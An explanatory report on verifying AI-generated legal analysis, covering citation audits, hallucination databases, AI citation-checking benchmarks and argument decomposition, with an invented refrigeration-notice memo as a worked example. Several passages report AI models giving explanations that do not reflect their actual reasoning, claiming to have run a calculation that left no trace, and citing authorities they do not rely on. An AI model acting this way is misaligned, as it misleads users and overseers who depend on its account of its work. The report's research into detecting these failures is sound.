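# Verifying AI-generated legal analysis when the checker cannot reproduce the reasoning

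## What checking legal analysis involves, and when the checker falls short

Legal analysis means working out what the law requires on a particular set of facts. The result is usually a memorandum or court filing that makes an argument and cites statutes and earlier court decisions. AI systems now write such documents in minutes. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI rose from 14% to 26% in a year. It also cites a survey of 112 federal judges, in which more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool and 30% used AI for legal research. Many people who go to court without a lawyer use AI too.

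All of them must decide whether to rely on the analysis they receive. Often they could not have written it themselves, at least not with the time and means they had. A person in that position is a checker. To be certain that the analysis is right, the checker would have to redo it, which the checker cannot do.

### The parts of a legal analysis

Lawyers commonly break an analysis into issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). In *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) use this scheme to work out what a judge would need from an AI system, and they place most of the difficulty in the rule and application parts.

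The issue is the question the facts raise, such as whether a buyer complained soon enough. To answer it, the writer looks for authorities, which are statutes, regulations and court decisions that support a legal claim. Some authorities are controlling, meaning the court deciding the matter must follow them. For example, a state's trial courts must follow its highest court's rulings on that state's law, while a judge may find a neighboring state's ruling persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. The writer must also use the version of a statute that was in force when the events happened, and notice when a special law, such as one on consumer sales, displaces a general one.

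The writer draws a rule from the authorities. With a court decision, this means finding the holding, the point of law that the court decided and that later courts may treat as precedent. Judges also make passing remarks that bind nobody and, as Linna and Linna point out, they do not label which statements are holdings and which are remarks. The writer then applies the rule to the facts. An earlier case governs a new one only if the two are alike in ways that matter legally, and counting similarities does not settle whether they are. Words such as "reasonable" are also hard to apply, because legislators leave them imprecise on purpose so that courts can judge case by case. A mistake at any of these points carries through to the conclusion.

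*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) lists the steps in verifying a scientific argument, and they apply to law almost unchanged. The reader has to find the main claims and the support for each, recover the unstated assumptions, and test whether the support holds. These steps take very different amounts of effort. Anyone with a legal database can confirm in a minute or so that a case exists, but recovering an unstated assumption requires understanding the argument well enough to see what it depends on.

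### An invented memo

The following example is an invention, made up to give the methods of checking something to work on. A company buys a refrigeration system for its warehouse. In March its staff notice that the temperature drifts. In September an engineer traces the drift to a defective compressor, and five weeks later the company notifies the seller. The statute requires notice "within a reasonable time of discovery". An AI system produces a 30-page memo with 40 citations and 120 separate claims, and the memo's conclusion is that the company gave notice in time. It has four defects:

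1. One of the citations is to a case that does not exist.
2. Another is to a real case, but the court in that case never held what the memo attributes to it. This is a misrepresented authority.
3. A controlling decision is missing. In it the state's highest court found a delay of one month too long for a commercial buyer on similar facts.
4. The memo takes "discovery" to mean the day in September when the company learned the cause. A court might instead choose the day in March when staff first saw that something was wrong, and the company would then have waited about seven months. The conclusion depends on this choice.

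A reader who knew nothing of these defects would see a well-organised document with a clear answer.

### Who cannot redo the work

A checker may lack time, access to sources, specialist knowledge, or the ability to keep a very long argument in mind. A supervising partner at a law firm may know the field and have every database, but have only an hour to check a memo that would take a week to research. A colleague may have the week but practise in another field. The remedy depends on what is missing, so a better database would not help the partner, and extra time would do little for someone who cannot tell a holding from a passing remark.

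Judges mostly lack the time to check legal analysis. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that courts have more to verify because both the number of filings and the number of citations in each filing are growing. They also report that publicly available collections of court decisions lack complete official page numbers. A reader without a commercial subscription therefore cannot always confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page.

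Small firms are short of time and support. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone, another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. This does not show that small firms check worse than large ones, because they make up much of the profession and the analysis does not measure their share of all litigation. Pfefferkorn describes the ordinary pressures of heavy caseloads, thin support, and dependence on the work of co-counsel and junior lawyers. Supervising partners also depend on other lawyers' work, as they did before AI.

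People without a lawyer tend to lack everything that checking requires. In the United States, low-income people get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid there. More people may now be going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoner petitions, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it, although the data cannot show that AI caused the increase.

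How such people check the advice they get is harder to observe. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people who had used AI for their own legal matters. Only 17.3% mentioned any independent check, whether against another AI model, an official source or a professional. Some of the others may have checked without saying so. But the paper also gives a reason to expect little checking. Users turned to AI because they lacked legal expertise, and they would need that expertise to judge whether the advice is correct. Instead, they judge what they can see, such as whether the text sounds like a lawyer wrote it.

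The number of citations in a complaint seems to be a poor guide to the strength of the case. Cohen-Sasson used features of writing style to flag complaints that AI had probably drafted. The flagged complaints contained markedly more citations than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%). These figures do not show that AI made the complaints worse, because people with weaker claims may be more inclined to use AI.

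### When checking is easier than producing

Checking work often takes far less skill and effort than doing it, so someone who cannot reproduce a legal analysis may still be able to check it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks lack this advantage. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and an essay full of factual statements may take longer to fact-check than to write. Preparation can make a task easier to check. For example, anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics paper.

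A legal memo contains tasks from the whole range. A checker can use a database of decisions to confirm that a case exists, but has no answer key for whether a court would count from March or September. Taken together, the 120 claims look much like Wei's essay.

Experiments in mathematics give some grounds for optimism. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models solved hard open-ended problems and then judged their own solutions step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were correct. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. This comparison somewhat overstates their skill at checking, because a model that approved every step without reading it would judge correctly exactly the share it had got right. Only the margin above that share reflects skill. Checking is also harder in law than in mathematics, because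 a step in a legal memo often rests on a court decision that the reader must find, whereas a mathematical step can usually be checked from what is on the page.

Checking is also difficult when many answers would be acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares producing an answer to throwing a dart. A bigger board is easier to hit, but judging darts near the edge requires knowing exactly where the edge is. An AI system needs to produce only one of the many possible competent memos on late notice, while the checker has to tell a bold but defensible argument from one that no court would accept.

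In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider a user who receives an argument they could not have produced, and propose that the user question it in small pieces. Someone who could not review a whole conference schedule in one sitting can still compare two entries and see whether they clash. This works only if the person can carry out each small check reliably, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a matter of effort, expertise, mental load and fatigue. Adding checks leaves less attention for each one and gives the checker more chances to reject a sound claim by mistake. The guarantees also cover only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "This case exists", and so may not cover "Discovery means learning the cause".

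AI researchers study the general problem of how a weaker judge can reliably supervise a more capable AI system, which they call scalable oversight. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues widened the definition to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two common approaches, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other, and cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Progress so far has come in limited settings, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. Much of this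 research also seeks better signals for training a model, whereas the legal checker has to make a decision about one finished document.

### Errors of commission and omission

Williams divides the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafting into two kinds. An error of commission is a mistake in the text, such as an invented case, a false quotation or a misstated holding, and the checker can compare it with the record. An error of omission is something missing that the text should contain, such as a controlling decision or an important fact. Nothing in the text reveals it, and Williams concludes that the checker can find it only by redoing the work the tool was supposed to do, so even a careful review of the output is not enough. Williams reports that a New York judge called the neglect of controlling appellate decisions a major fault of AI-generated filings.

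Research on AI models points to a similar asymmetry. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that listing every item that ought to be there is harder than judging an item that someone presents. A lawyer who is handed the missing decision on late notice will see at once that it matters, but nothing in the memo would prompt the lawyer to think of it.

Williams's conclusion applies most strictly to a checker who has only the document. A checker with a database can redo only the search for controlling decisions on this statute. That is still research and requires knowing what to search for, but it is much less than a week's work.

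In the invented memo, the non-existent case and the misrepresented authority are both errors of commission, but the non-existent case is easier to catch. No5, a barristers' chambers in England, noted in a 2026 commentary that a fake citation can be exposed by checking an external register, while an answer that cites only real authorities can still misread them or miss the distinction that controls the case. The missing decision is an omission. The reading of "discovery" fits neither category well. It appears in the memo, but no record will prove it false, and a reader would be far less likely to go wrong if the memo also mentioned the March date.

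### Why the AI's explanation is weak evidence

A checker who is short of time may turn to the AI system's own account of its reasoning. Many systems write out steps before giving an answer (researchers call this a chain of thought), but these steps may not be an accurate record of how the system reached the answer, even though they look like one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard method of carrying the 1. When given a harder problem and a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint and supplied steps that led to it.

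The same thing happens without hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered no to both and gave a plausible argument each time, changing the facts or the standard of comparison to fit the answer. This happened in 0.04% of pairs for the most faithful model and about 13% for the least faithful.

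In law, the worry is that a model may cite an authority without relying on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case fixed and swapped the legal authority that they asked a model to apply. Their cleanest test used confidentiality agreements, with cases where the correct answer was yes under one contractual obligation and no under the other. A model that followed the obligation should therefore have changed its verdict every time. The six models changed it in 50.0% to 66.7% of cases. Each model was tested on only twelve cases, and the models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They also made many ordinary mistakes on this task, so some of the unchanged verdicts are surely plain errors. The percentages should not be applied to the much stronger systems of late 2026, but the experiment does establish that a model can name the right authority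 and reach a verdict that does not depend on it.

However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task, and hard legal questions may often require such reasoning. An argument can also be sound even if the model reached its conclusion another way. The checker can ask whether a case supports a rule, and whether the rule fits the facts, without knowing anything about the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency.

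An explanation is much weaker as evidence of the work behind it. Anthropic's researchers also observed a model claim to have run a calculation, but could find no trace of it. Suppose the invented memo came with a note that the system had reviewed every appellate decision on the notice statute. A checker worried about omissions would welcome the note, but would have no reason to give it more credit than the model's claim about the calculation unless a log of the actual searches supported it.

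## Auditing the citations

A citation audit checks every authority that a document cites. The checker confirms that each one exists, that the document identifies and quotes it correctly, that it is still good law, and that it supports the claim attached to it. The checks get harder in roughly that order. Most of the work is comparing the document with an outside record, but the last check takes real legal skill.

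A US case citation contains several facts, any of which can be wrong. *Who Checks the Citations?* gives the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". Aves and Shah are the parties. The case begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter, second series, a set of books that publishes court decisions. Page 767 supports the writer's point, and the brackets give the court and the year.

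### What each check requires

Anyone can look up most US cases for free to check that they exist. CourtListener, an online archive owned by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a lookup page that opens the case at a given citation. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that the page handles one citation at a time. Developers can send a whole brief to a companion service, which compares the brief's citations with more than 18 million on file.

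If the lookup finds a case, the case exists, but a case it doesn't find may still be genuine. *Who Checks the Citations?* examined 27,949 different citations from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, and most of those used numbers that the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis assign to decisions. Checking such a citation may require a subscription or a fee for each search, and commercial providers have charged up to $100 for a single query. Checking is easier in Canada, where the free national database CanLII has generally complete coverage of court decisions after 2001. One Canadian tribunal remarked that confirming a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

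The checker also has to compare the case name in the document with the name of the case at the cited volume and page. One ChatGPT model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lookup that reported only whether there was a case at that volume and page would have passed the citation.

Gaps in free collections make page references harder to check. When the researchers had AI systems retrieve opinions from free sources, 19.9% of the opinions had no usable text or no page numbers. A wrong page number is often a minor error, but it leaves the reader searching a long opinion for a passage that may not be there.

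To check a quotation, the checker needs the text of the opinion and a search function. In one Colorado case, a party attributed to the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* a sentence saying that courts have an inherent power "to police themselves", but the decision contains no such sentence. A search would have shown this immediately. Searches can also flag trivial differences, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking".

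An accurately quoted case may no longer be good law, because a later court may have overruled it or a higher court may have set it aside. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions have treated a case. The established citators come with paid research subscriptions, and CourtListener does not yet offer one. Hicks reports that Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on a set of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

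Even a citator can miss reliance on overruled law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. One tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the tool relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker who looked up only the cited case would have found nothing wrong.

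The last check is whether the cited source supports the claim. Magesh and colleagues say the reader has to open the source, understand it, assess its authority and compare it with the claim. A free copy of the opinion is usually enough for this, so the main limits for most checkers are skill and time.

Court rules cover the easy checks more fully than this one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one state's rule change requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". New York's model rule, which Williams describes, calls for careful review in general terms but names only fabricated or fictitious material as a defect.

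### How common bad citations are

The best-known record of AI errors in court is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept since 2025. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers cases in which generative AI produced hallucinations (false material presented as fact), typically fake citations, and leaves out fake citations unrelated to AI. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

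This count is little help in estimating the share of filings that contain errors. It is also certainly too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) explains that many errors go unnoticed, judges do not mention all the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in databases that outsiders can search.

The number of cases has been falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and considers the overall number of cases small. Part of the decline could also be due to filers being more careful, or to judges no longer bothering to write about the problem.

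*Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight versions of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default free model at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers gave the models 92 drafting requests and looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations that came back. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models led either to no real case or to a real case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which are harder to check.

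These figures are already out of date. The closest evidence on models from late 2026 concerns academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes a report in *Nature* on a retest of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The new models never or almost never attributed information to non-existent academic sources. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for legal citations. The improvement probably carries over in part, particularly where a model can search a legal database, but many people still use older models.

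If invented cases become rare, misrepresented authorities and false quotations will make up more of the remaining errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented authorities and 20% false quotations. The true share of misrepresented authorities is probably higher, since someone has to read the case to notice them.

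### Giving the audit to an AI system

A person needs several hours to audit a document with 40 citations properly, so it is natural to ask an AI system to do it, but the system needs access to a database. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models that had to work from memory, using about 24,000 questions based on 1,000 US court opinions. When asked for the authorities that a court had relied on, no model scored above 7 out of 100. A model that failed nearly always named a specific wrong case instead of answering that it did not know. Telling three smaller models not to guess made two of them express uncertainty much more often, but none of them got better at finding the right citation.

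The same models scored between 41 and 96 when they had to judge a citation or case they were given. On one task, deciding whether a cited case was the right one, a small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters got the top score of 96, while the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70. The small model is unlikely to have memorized more case law, so its score may partly reflect a tendency to give one kind of answer. A checker who asks a chatbot with no search tool whether a cited case is real should put little weight on the reply.

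*Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI systems that could look things up. The researchers built a benchmark called LePhantomCite, 1,300 short texts in which any errors were known. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs, all from before 2022 so that AI was unlikely to have helped write them, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts were older AI models' statements of what a real case had held. The researchers checked each statement against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. An earlier test, which passed a statement if two AI outputs agreed, had accepted 115. The 1,300 texts contain 4,499 citations, and 1,107 of those have an error.

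The main system was an agent, an AI model that can use tools over many steps. It first listed every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt and marked each one as pending. At each step it chose one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation on CourtListener, searching the web or searching inside an opinion it had already found. It then marked items as correct or false where it had enough evidence, and continued until it had finished or used up 30 steps.

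Checking a citation could be laborious. One excerpt quoted two phrases from pages 608 and 609 of a Supreme Court decision, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. The agent looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the database lists cases by their first page. It worked out that the case began on page 599, retrieved the opinion and found both phrases, but this copy had no page numbers. At step 28, a web search finally turned up other documents that showed the pages.

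The researchers measured recall, the share of real errors that a system found, and precision, the share of flagged errors that were real. They ran the agent with several models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. They also tested Anthropic's Claude Code agent with the company's Opus 4.8 model.

| Error | How the researchers produced it | GPT-5 recall | Claude Code recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented reporter, volume and page | 100.0% | 93.5% |
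| Name and address do not match | Swapped in the name or address of another real case | 100.0% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page reference to an earlier page of the same case | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| False quotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Altered the stated holding, or used an older model's false statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors | | 84.4% | 62.8% |

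GPT-5 found more errors of every type than Claude Code, but it also raised far more false alarms. About six in ten of its alarms were mistaken (40.8% precision), compared with about one in four of Claude Code's (76.1% precision). A lawyer about to file a brief might prefer GPT-5's results, since a missed error could have serious consequences and there is only one document to check, while a court clerk with a stack of filings might prefer fewer alarms.

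Some of these scores would not carry over to real documents. The planted non-existent citations named reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which are easier to detect than an invented case in a real reporter. Most of the misrepresented holdings came from older AI models that worked only from a citation. Such models can get the whole subject of a case wrong, which is easier to catch than a slight overstatement of its holding. But the false quotations were a demanding test, because a single changed word is easy to overlook.

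The excerpts were also short, with a median of two citations each, while the longest brief in the researchers' collection has more than 1,000. GPT-5 still ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. Newer models would probably waste fewer steps, but they would still struggle with page references because they cannot read page numbers that the database does not contain.

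Some of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by human lawyers. The agent found more than ten such errors in briefs that predate ChatGPT, including misspelled party names, wrong volume numbers, and a quotation reading "so theoretical and broad" where the court had written "so abstract and sweeping". The researchers then corrected their answer key.

### Why most alarms may be false

Gaps in free databases cause many false alarms. The test texts in *Who Checks the Citations?* included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively weak model, wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that the citation was invented. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. These stronger systems also checked other sources. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations that way and left 33 undecided, which is the right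 response when the evidence is insufficient.

In one run, GPT-5 could not find a 2006 decision, *Walters v. Benedict College*, so it searched the web and accepted the case after finding a federal court document that cited it. The decision was genuine, but invented cases can also appear in court documents, because judges quote invented citations when they criticize them. So an agent or person who finds a citation in a later opinion needs to read what the opinion says about it. UNC Law Library discusses how legal databases represent these hallucinated authorities.

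False alarms matter more when errors are rare. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, far more than most real documents would have. Suppose instead that 2% of citations are bad, and that the audit catches 84% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. These rates are assumptions, but the 84% is close to GPT-5's recall, and a tool that flagged every citation missing from CourtListener would wrongly flag about 10% of genuine ones for that reason alone.

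Out of 1,000 citations, 20 are then bad and 980 are good. The audit flags about 17 of the bad ones and 98 of the good ones, making 115 alarms, of which only about 15% are real. In general, if b is the share of citations that are bad, r is the recall and f is the share of good citations that the audit wrongly flags, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f).

Better recall would barely raise the audit's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. If it caught every bad citation but still flagged 10% of the good ones, its precision would be only 17%. If it kept its recall of 84% but flagged just 1% of good citations, its precision would be 63%. A tool that can search a complete database may therefore help a checker more than one with a cleverer model. Precision also depends on who or what wrote the document. In the drafting experiment, 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations were bad. At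 that rate, with the original recall and 10% false-alarm rate, about 37% of alarms would be real.

The audit can still be useful when this figure is low. In the example, the checker has to review 115 citations instead of 1,000, and about 0.4% of the citations that pass are bad, compared with 2% of all citations before the audit. A document with 40 citations has about a 55% chance of containing at least one bad citation before the audit, and about a 12% chance afterward if the checker resolves every alarm correctly. These chances assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster, fewer documents will contain any, but those that do will tend to contain several.

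A checker may tire of false alarms and begin to dismiss them. An alarm about a missing case takes a minute or two to resolve with a Westlaw subscription. A checker without one may be unable to resolve it, and then has to choose between deleting a citation that is probably good and filing one that might be invented.

Corrections need an audit too. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft Claude had written. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

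### Checking that the source supports the claim

When a system draws on a real database, its citations usually lead to real documents, and the remaining errors are in its claims about them. Magesh and colleagues showed this in the spring of 2024 by putting more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools that searched a legal collection before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Two of the tools hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and the third on about 33%. The tools have changed a great deal since then, so these rates are a poor guide to today's products, but the examples show which errors a support check has to catch.

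In one answer, a tool stated that when a lender takes the collateral for a fraudulent loan, part of the loan money has been returned. It cited *Robers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court had rejected that view. In another, a tool described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck the law down. In a third, a tool stated that a court had recognized users' "full intellectual property protection" for things they made in an online game. Those words appear in the opinion, but they describe an announcement by the company that ran the game. A hurried checker who searched for the quoted words would have found them and might have stopped there.

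A claim may be true even if the cited source does not support it. Magesh and colleagues call such true claims "misgrounded." Their example is a response that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A checker who finds that a citation does not support a claim still has to find out whether another source does.

Experts do not always agree on whether an answer passes. A fourth reader scored 48 of the answers without seeing the earlier scores, and agreed with them 85.4% of the time on whether an answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. All the readers had legal expertise and written instructions, so a checker with neither will probably get more of these judgments wrong. An AI system's score on such a task also means less once it approaches the rate at which experts agree with each other.

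*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a check of whether the cited sources support a legal answer as part of the drafting process. One AI model writes an answer from eight passages found by a search and attaches a citation to each claim. A second copy of the model then receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind it. It splits the draft's explanation into separate claims and labels each one supported, partly supported, unsupported, or cited to the wrong source. The reader receives the answer with the list of labeled claims.

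On 185 legal questions, GANDR reached a "strict accuracy" of 70.8%, against 59.5% for the best of the five systems it was compared with. An answer counted as strictly accurate if its conclusion was right and every citation led to one of the retrieved passages. The term overstates what was measured, because a citation could meet this standard without supporting its claim.

Qian and colleagues also credit none of the improvement to the audit. In 98.6% of runs, the system accepted the first draft because its format was correct, regardless of the audit's verdicts on its claims. In an earlier design, a draft had to pass the claim-by-claim audit before the system would accept it, and strict accuracy fell to 48.1%. The audit rejected nearly everything, and the answers got worse with each rewrite. A checker therefore has reason to use the verdicts as a guide to what to read, and to be wary of an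 answer that a system has rewritten until it passed its own audit.

The audit was a fairly good guide to what to read. Two people with legal training judged 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. Against their judgments, the audit's precision was 0.80 and its recall 0.88, so it missed about one in eight of the claims that lacked full support. It was much less reliable at identifying what was wrong, since its four verdicts agreed only weakly with the annotators' labels. The test was also easier than auditing a real memo, where the auditor may have to find the source first, because the right material for each question was already in a small collection. The audit's precision would fall if a smaller share of claims were faulty, as in the calculation above.

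One claim in the published example's draft answer is that a marketing agreement "does not address ownership of intellectual property". The citation is to a clause about sharing revenue, and the audit correctly marked the claim as unsupported. The claim might still be true, but no single clause can prove that something is absent from a contract, however good the model is. Legal memos contain many such claims, for example that "no court in this state has decided the question". A checker can confirm them only by reading the whole contract or repeating the search.

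### A clean audit and a bad argument

Suppose the checker audits the invented memo about the refrigeration system. The checker finds the non-existent case by looking it up and the misrepresented authority by reading it carefully, then removes both. The other 38 citations pass every check. The memo still concludes that the company gave notice in time, leaves out the controlling decision, and counts from September instead of March. A citator's list of later cases might lead the checker to the missing decision, but the audit doesn't require anyone to read that list.

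A citation audit cannot settle the choice between March and September, because it only checks whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. The memo might cite a case in which a court accepted notice six weeks after discovery, and describe that case accurately. Whether the case helps this buyer depends on what the court meant by discovery and how similar the two buyers are. The memo's answer depends on those judgments, but it may cite no source for them.

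Hicks gives evidence that AI-written briefs can combine real citations with poor arguments. In a recent test by the legal AI company Harvey, the cited cases were real, but even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments that earlier filings had made. Hicks's remedy is a lawyer who knows the client and the case, but many people who rely on AI don't have one.

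## Breaking the argument into steps that can be checked

A citation audit does not check the reasoning between the citations. The checker can test some of that reasoning through decomposition, which means splitting the analysis into smaller claims or steps and checking them one at a time. Someone who could not have written the memo about the refrigeration system may still be able to confirm that the company notified the seller five weeks after the engineer found the defect.

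### Dividing an analysis by its legal form

The IRAC scheme already divides an analysis into issue, rule, application and conclusion. The rule often divides further, because many statutes set a test made up of elements, which are conditions that must all hold before the legal consequence follows. The memo's statute requires notice "within a reasonable time of discovery", so the memo can reach its conclusion only through steps like these:

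| Part | What the memo has to establish | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The dispute turns on whether notice was timely | A specialist |
| Rule | This statute governs the sale | A specialist |
| Rule | "Discovery" means learning the cause of the defect | A specialist, though anyone can see that it is a choice |
| Rule | Courts accept delays of about this length | A specialist with a database |
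| Application | The company learned the cause in September | Anyone with the engineer's report |
| Application | It notified the seller five weeks later | Anyone with the letter |
| Application | Five weeks was reasonable for this buyer | A specialist |
| Conclusion | The company gave notice in time | Anyone, if all the other steps hold |

A non-specialist can check the two dates and whether the conclusion follows, but errors in the memo were least likely in those steps.

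Dividing the argument into steps still helps with the two defects that a citation audit missed. Once the meaning of "discovery" is on its own line, a reader who knows the facts can ask "discovery of what?" and remember that staff noticed the drift in March. The line about acceptable delays exposes an omission that someone can research by checking whether the state's highest court has ruled on how long a commercial buyer may wait. In the invented example it has, and it found one month too long. The memo's conclusion is therefore doubtful even if the court counts from September.

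Whoever writes the list has to know what belongs on it. If the AI system that wrote the memo also writes the list, it may leave out the same step it overlooked in the memo. Some steps do not appear in the statute's wording. Linna and Linna point out that legal systems have complex and often unwritten rules about the burden of proof, which decide who loses when the evidence is insufficient. If no record shows when staff first noticed the drift, the case might depend on which side has to prove the date.

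A non-specialist can also approve a step that sounds right in ordinary language but is wrong in law. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, give the example of Marla, who moves to Denver for a two-year course and has not decided whether to stay. One step in an AI system's answer described Marla's intent as somewhat ambiguous, and most readers would agree. But the legal question was whether Marla intended to remain indefinitely, and having no definite plan to leave is enough to meet that test. The answer correctly concluded that Marla was domiciled in Colorado, despite the faulty step.

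### Automated step checkers

Such cases were common in the experiment behind the example. Mishra and colleagues gave five models 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, with the relevant law included in each question. GPT-4o chose the right answer 73.7% of the time, but only 44.5% of its responses had both the right answer and error-free reasoning. Newer models would do much better. But a correct conclusion is probably still weak evidence of correct steps, because a multiple-choice question has few possible conclusions and many ways to reach each one.

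An automated checker, also running on GPT-4o, did most of this marking. Compared with human annotators on 120 responses, it found about 87% of the faulty steps. It had more trouble detecting omissions when all the stated steps were correct. Most steps only restated material from the question, and the errors were concentrated in the few that drew a new inference. A high share of correct steps can therefore hide an error in an inference that the conclusion depends on.

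Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, built a system that checks each step before going on to the next. Its task is to predict whether a court will grant or reject a claim. One model identifies the points in dispute and reasons through them, while a second model scores each step on three measures:

- Correctness is whether the step fits the facts and follows legal logic.
- Progressiveness is how far the step moves the analysis toward a judgment.
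- Potential is how likely the analysis is to end in the correct judgment if it continues from this step.

The system keeps the lowest of the three scores, so a good score cannot make up for a bad one. A step with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 gets 0.4. A step that gets less than 0.5 counts as an error. The system assigns the error to one of eight types and tries a matching repair, such as looking up the statute again or tracing a statement back to the facts.

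LegalReasoner matched the court's decision 80.27% of the time on Hong Kong cases. The same underlying model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, matched it 72.37% of the time after ordinary training on the cases. LegalReasoner's rate was 74.49% without checking and repair, so most of its advantage came from those two steps.

These figures depend on what the researchers counted as a good step. GPT-4 labeled the training steps for correctness and progressiveness by comparing each one with the court's reasoning and decision. For potential, a model completed the analysis several times from each step, and the label was the share of completions that reached the court's decision. A careful argument for counting from September would therefore get a low potential score in a case that the buyer lost. The checker learns to recognize reasoning that leads to the court's decision, which is useful for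 prediction but is not the same as recognizing legally sound reasoning.

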